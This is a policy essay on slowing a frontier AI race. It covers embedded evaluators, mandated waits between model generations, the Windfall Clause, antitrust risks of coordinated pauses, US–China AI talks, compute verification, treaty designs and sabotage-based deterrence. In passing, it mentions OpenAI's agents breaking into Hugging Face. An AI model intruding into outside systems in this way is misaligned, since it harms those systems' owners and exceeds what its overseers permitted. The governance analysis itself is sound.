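This is strong evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. It applies only partly to AI, because the second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe. Random assignment would also make little difference while only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models.

Embedded evaluators could see things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a safety team losing an argument or a test that nobody had time to finish. But Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who can see a problem and still fail to get it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them fast enough. An evaluator inside an AI company would need a regulator to report to and a deadline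 for the company's response.

The public also needs enough information to judge the evaluator's work. METR reported that Anthropic's capability progress had almost doubled in the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI, but Diario TI notes that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal standards, along with disclosures about how well people are overseeing automated AI research. Companies would have to report significant changes within four business days, the same deadline American companies generally face for telling investors about major events.

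Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body, which could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models and could revise its rules faster than Congress can revise laws. But the largest companies might write standards that they already meet and that their smaller rivals could not afford to meet. The American securities industry limits this risk by having a public regulator oversee its private one. Brokers who deal with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel them, and a government commission approves its rules. A standards body that AI developers could leave whenever they liked would have the same weakness as their voluntary commitments.

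### A speed limit on self-improvement

The proposed waiting period is unusual because it slows developers more as AI research gets faster. Suppose each new generation of models takes 120 days of research, none of which can happen during the wait. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 210. If AI cuts the research to 30 days, the same waits triple or quadruple the cycle. Even if the research took no time, a company could complete only about six generations a year with the shorter wait or four with the longer one.

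Researchers could use the time to study the new model before it helped design its successor. Every domestic rival would have to wait too, so none could take advantage of another's caution.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the proposed waits too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Even with the waits, four to six large advances a year could outrun safety research, which supports his view. An agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than its initial length.

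Companies could also avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps, none of which counted as a large advance. To prevent this, the agency would have to measure the total progress since the last wait. It would also need to see how companies used their models internally, which is difficult without an embedded evaluator or detailed records.

### Sharing the winner's prize

Liability and testing do little to reduce the reward for winning. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share would rise as profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent of the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20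 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

If world product is $100 trillion, a company has to start giving once its profit reaches $100 billion. A company with a profit of $5 trillion would give away $809 billion, or about 16 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies may agree to this because such profits are unlikely and a promise to share them costs little today.

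The effect on racing depends on who gets the money. In the numerical version of Abraham and colleagues' model given earlier, the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a player who accelerates alone gains 16 in expected reward. If the added risk of catastrophe lowers the player's expected reward by 10, accelerating is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the gap between winning and losing falls from 80 to below 50. The winner would have to give slightly more than 30 to charity to narrow the gap that much, but only slightly more than 15 to the loser, because each unit given to the loser narrows the gap by two.

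A clause written to help the world's poor would therefore do less to slow a race than one that also compensated rivals, though it might be fairer. It could even make a race worse. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, argued in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that a chief executive who controlled the donations would gain more from winning, because the clause would move money from shareholders to causes the executive chose.

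The schedule also lets the winner keep most of the profits, and a company or government that wants power may care little about losing 16 per cent of them. The main difficulty is that companies may not keep the promise. The nearest real example was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which the company removed when it was still far from earning profits on this scale. A tax with the same schedule would be harder to abandon than a company's pledge, but companies would have a very strong incentive to lobby against it or move their profits elsewhere.

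### Why antitrust law treats tests and slowdowns differently

Developers that agree with each other to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the companies' reasons.

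Joint safety testing normally comes under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Neither agreed to sell less or charge more, and customers could benefit from safer products. An agreement to delay new models looks much more like a limit on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four designs for a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In each, a developer pauses when tests find dangerous capabilities in its own or another company's model.

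| Design | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Assurance that rivals will pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement | Weak |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | High, because it may be illegal *per se* | Strong, if someone can enforce it |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor | Lower, but still present | Fairly strong |
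| A law requires the pause | None | Strongest |

The features that make a pause credible also increase the legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a plaintiff would use commitments, notices, inspections and penalties to prove an agreement. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the developers could not rely on suing a company that broke the agreement.

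Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored AI pause more leniently because the harm it aims to prevent could be catastrophic and would fall on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

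On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, who they say would get less for their money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept the need to slow development for safety but object to the companies arranging it privately.

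When the Associated Press reported the suit the next day, the class was still a proposal and the companies had not commented. The allegations remain unproven. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, and rivals' public statements supporting the same idea may not be enough. The companies also released a series of new models in November, which makes it harder to argue that subscribers lost anything.

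### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

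Critics suspect that the companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect their market. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said he would never agree to an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that genuine safety work doesn't need one because the law already allows it.

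Kanter's argument is convincing for joint testing and for sharing information about attacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement reassuring companies that exchanged technical information about cyber threats, and officials could issue a similar one for AI. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer that has a concern. But the 2014 statement does not cover agreements about when to release products or how fast to develop them. Official guidance also cannot stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

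A narrow antitrust exemption could require government approval of each agreement, public records, open membership and an expiry date. The US Defense Production Act already provides something similar for emergencies. It can give companies a defence against antitrust claims for agreements that the government supervises, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to slow AI.

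Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace of AI development by law. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another, and the law would also bind a developer that refused to sign an agreement. An antitrust exemption would still be useful if Congress could not agree on such a law, but it would let the least cautious company stay out of the agreement.

### What one country can do alone

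Moving abroad would not help developers much against a rule that applies to everyone who sells in a country, although they sometimes warn that strict rules will drive them to move. The European Union's AI Act covers models on the European market wherever developers build them. Makers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A country with a large market could similarly require foreign developers to carry insurance before they sell there. Without that requirement, its courts might award damages against a company that had no local assets to seize.

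Developers can more easily escape rules about training and internal use, because a country cannot readily inspect data centres abroad. A developer could train models in another country and sell only those that passed a test at home. Moving skilled staff and huge numbers of chips is slow and expensive, so a modest rule probably would not lead many developers to move, though a long national pause might.

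The designs that depend on everyone slowing down also lose much of their value if only one country adopts them. Suppose American developers have to wait 60 to 90 days between model generations, Chinese developers never wait, and each day of waiting shortens the American lead by a day. A six-month lead would be gone after two or three waits, and a one-year lead after four to six. That leaves time for some safety work, but under a permanent American speed limit, developers outside its reach would eventually set the pace. A Windfall Clause that binds only American companies also loses much of its value, because it does not reduce the prize for a foreign winner. An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from European competition law or oblige any Chinese developer to join them.

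## Agreements between states

A rule that binds only one country's developers leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, so a lasting slowdown would need an agreement between governments. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all the leading models. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments competed over chips and began to talk about accidents, but they announced no limit on what either country may build.

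### What the United States and China have done

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its plan for keeping the American lead in AI. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it changed its policy several times in 2025. In April it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it was allowing them again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200.

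China can also use export bans to apply pressure. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for American chip controls. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Each country can therefore act alone to harm the other economically, as the European Union could in its steel dispute with the United States. The two countries could use this leverage to enforce an AI agreement, but so far they have used it in their trade dispute.

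China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

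Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. But neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the next round to settle which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

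The United States tightened its chip controls while these talks continued. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them in other countries. A new rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, which was the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

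At that summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A day later he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks mentions that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In China's account, Xi asked only that both countries keep AI under human control.

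The United States and China scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Both governments benefit from being warned about an accident, and neither gives up any capability by warning the other. Their willingness to set up a channel for such warnings is therefore weak evidence that they would accept limits.

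### Are they racing for the same prize?

After the summit, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said that attackers were using Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner and others who see AI as a decisive contest fear that a country a few months behind might never catch up or be able to defend itself.

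Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes that both countries are in such a contest. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could help start one. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who assume such an effort exists may bring one about.

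The stag hunt from the opening section shows how this could happen. Each player holds back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will. Suppose both governments start out 65 per cent sure, and a year of speeches about winning lowers this to 55 per cent. Both then race, although their preferences have not changed, and each can point to the other's conduct as proof that it was right.

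Some of the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services. But Alibaba's chief executive said a month later that his company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese companies have also had fewer advanced chips than American ones, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those companies have built smaller systems by choice.

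Chinese experts discussed slowing AI development at a forum in Hong Kong in the week after Amodei and Altman published their November essays. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that leading participants rejected a general slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Neither described AI development as a contest for supremacy, though academics may not know what their government intends.

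An agreement may be necessary even if China has no plan to win a race, because a country that develops AI quickly for economic reasons could also build a system it can't control. China's aims matter more for what an agreement would have to offer. A government that mainly wants growth might accept technology or trade in return for restraint, but one that wants dominance probably would not.

### What inspectors could count

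Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. An agreement could require manufacturers to register every chip and owners to report its location. The American rule on remote access already makes exporters keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An international register would need similar records from both sides.

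It would also have to find undeclared chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China also makes some of its own chips, which a register based on foreign suppliers would miss.

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings and cooling equipment, and inspectors can compare electricity records with the number of chips declared. A cluster of 750 chips is easier to hide because it needs only about one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

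Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would also keep the training data and a log of the training. Inspectors could later repeat short stretches of training and check whether the results matched the saved records.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a developer used 5 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden project, and inspecting any one of those chips would expose the violation, a random sample of 60 declared chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling declared chips would not detect a secret data centre, so inspectors would first need a reliable count of chips.

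*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examines how states could check work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Combining imperfect checks can make them more reliable. If three independent methods each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But Baker and colleagues warn that developers have yet to build or properly test many of the necessary devices.

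Better algorithms make agreements to limit computing power harder to sustain over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A limit would have to fall as quickly to keep the same capability out of reach. Researchers can also develop better algorithms without a large data centre.

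### What inspections would give away

To repeat a training run, inspectors need the data, code and model weights, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. They might also learn about military uses or weaknesses in a data centre's defences. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often reject arms control agreements because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may expose so much that it makes the inspected state less secure.

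One possible solution is to run the checks on a sealed computer in the developer's own country. It would repeat a sample of the training and report only whether the developer had kept to the agreement. But both states would have to trust the computer. The inspected state would worry that it was secretly transmitting data, and the other state would worry that someone had rigged it to report compliance. They could build it together from randomly chosen parts and each take some of the parts apart to inspect them, though experts would still need time to test whether the design could withstand attack.

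Verification is probably good enough now to detect a very large undeclared AI project, but not to reassure a government that believes a small hidden one could decide the future.

### Four possible agreements

Proposals for international AI institutions differ in how much they ask members to give up.

| Design | Who joins | Why members stay | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection agency** | States with large data centres | They learn whether others are keeping to the limits | The agency reports it, and other states decide on a penalty |
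| **Joint research project** | States that can supply money, chips or researchers | They share the results | Its partners can expel it, but it keeps what it has learned |
| **Access club** | States whose AI rules meet a common standard | They get chips or markets that outsiders cannot | It loses that access |
| **Treaty to halt superintelligence** | The United States and China first, then others | They fear losing control of a superintelligence | Members respond with penalties and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |

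An inspection agency works best if members are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to keep the agreement as long as the others do, because the agency mainly assures members that others are complying. It is the least demanding design, and a state could support it without settling on a long-term goal. If a member gains from breaking the agreement even when others keep it, the agency can only report the violation. The response would then depend on other governments, and the UN Security Council is unlikely to act against a permanent member such as the United States or China.

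A joint research project would reduce the reward for winning alone, which in Gan's model drives much of the danger. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), with a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. Members of an AI project might gain a military advantage by taking its findings home, which is not true of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that supporters often use as a comparison. Without a ban on outside work, a government could send some researchers to the project and have others use the findings in a secret national programme.

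In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues propose a version of the access club. An international organisation would certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also deny them chips. Because AI may soon contribute to almost everything countries sell, the import ban would be harder to apply than the one in the ozone treaty and could cover a much broader category of goods than the chip restrictions.

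The value of access to foreign chips depends on whether a country can make its own. Suppose a country would gain 16 by racing while others hold back, but lose 24 without foreign chips, so it stays in the club. If its own factories can replace two-thirds of that loss, the penalty falls to 8 and it leaves. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, chips may still give the United States considerable leverage.

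Current US export controls deny China the best American chips however carefully it regulates AI, so they give it no reason to regulate more carefully. To make the controls work like a club, which reserves benefits for members that follow its rules, the United States would have to promise China better chips in return for verified restraint, and China would have to believe the promise.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

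The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored. Member states would also prohibit research that could bring superintelligence closer or help developers evade the limits.

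Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to register it and put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips fit in two standard servers. At typical efficiency, they would take about five years to reach the upper limit and about 18 days to reach the lower one. The low threshold leaves a wide margin against cheating by combining several small clusters, but it would also bring many universities and ordinary businesses under international supervision.

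The treaty would require members to give up a technology from which they expect great wealth and military power, so they would have a strong reason to stay only if they shared the draft's view of the danger. The draft concedes that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. According to the draft, the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could make it less effective.

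### Sharing technology instead of paying

A country that is behind in AI may refuse a freeze on development because it would make its rival's lead permanent. The leading country could offer money, but the lagging one might take it and keep racing. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager argue in their working paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that sharing technology can sustain such a bargain where payment would fail.

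For example, suppose the laggard expects to gain 30 from building a powerful AI and to spend 20 building it, for a net gain of 10. If the leader pays it 15 in advance to stop, the laggard keeps the 15 whether or not it stops, and it still gains 10 by racing. Suppose instead that the leader shares medical and industrial systems that give the laggard 18 of the 30 it wanted. Building its own AI would then bring only another 12 and still cost 20, so the laggard stops even though nobody can force it to.

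The leader could also pay in instalments and stop if the laggard resumed racing. But the leader would have to detect the breach, and the laggard might fear that the payments would end anyway once its programme had fallen too far behind to restart. Technology that the laggard already has doesn't depend on the leader's promise to keep paying.

The arrangement fails if the shared technology makes racing much cheaper. In the example, if the laggard's cost fell from 20 to 10, it would race again for the remaining 12. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The leader could reduce this risk by offering access to AI services over the internet while keeping the models themselves. It could then cut off a country that cheated, but it could also cut off one that had kept its word, so the laggard would find this access less reassuring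 than having the models.

Sharing also does little for a country that wants an advantage over its rival, since both would have the same technology. Sharing fits the economic motives that Ó hÉigeartaigh sees in Chinese policy better than it fits a contest for supremacy. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none, so American policy is moving away from sharing.

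### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rival states would keep a treaty, and would rely on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, set out this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then bomb data centres if the cyberattacks failed. Every state would know this, so none could count on a sprint for superintelligence succeeding. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

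The threat addresses the commitment problem without requiring trust. A state that broke a promise to hold back would lose its project and the money it had spent. Data centres are large, fixed targets. Under the strategy, they would be located away from cities to reduce the danger to civilians, and states would make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Under nuclear deterrence a state can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate after an attack. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, probably on incomplete evidence. The threat of sabotage also gives the rival a reason to work faster or hide the project. A cyberattack might cause only a short delay, and an air strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war far more destructive than losing a contest over AI.

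False alarms add to the risk. Suppose two states each have a 3 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one unjustified attack over ten years would be 46 per cent. Inspections and the incident channel could make such errors less likely, so the threat of sabotage would work better with an agreement than without one.

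An attack can also strengthen the project it was meant to stop. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to commit far more resources to a secret weapons programme. Software and researchers are easier to move than a reactor, so AI developers might recover faster.

### Who would control the controllers?

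An international body could become more dangerous the more effectively it controlled AI. If a single project had the only legal frontier models, any member state or group of insiders that took it over would gain enormous power. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raised a similar concern about combining Western companies' efforts. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey them, and very capable AI might do their work instead. An international project would spread formal control among more governments, but it would still remove outside competitors who could resist.

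Monitoring systems could be dangerous too. Devices that detect whether a company is training a forbidden model might also let an agency watch customers or shut down a government's computers. Baker and colleagues want safeguards against such abuse. An agency that could carry out inspections but could not build AI or disable chips would have much less power than a joint laboratory. A treaty could also require several countries' consent for the most intrusive inspections, but these vetoes would make it easier for a violator's allies to protect it.

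These dangers have to be compared with what would happen without an agreement. If Aschenbrenner is right, a company or government that won a race could hold similar power with fewer legal limits. The objection is therefore much stronger against a joint monopoly on advanced AI than against inspections.

Other countries may object that the United States and China would negotiate rules to preserve their own position. A treaty that froze capabilities would leave poorer countries dependent on the few that already had advanced models and data centres. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The rivalry between the United States and China can also burden other countries. To keep chips from reaching China, the November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand,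 except to qualifying American-owned companies.

An agreement could guarantee access to AI services for countries that give up developing their own systems, much as the ozone treaty's fund helped poorer members comply. These countries would also need votes on how that access worked. Otherwise the two leading powers could withdraw it, and countries without their own systems would have little to bargain with.
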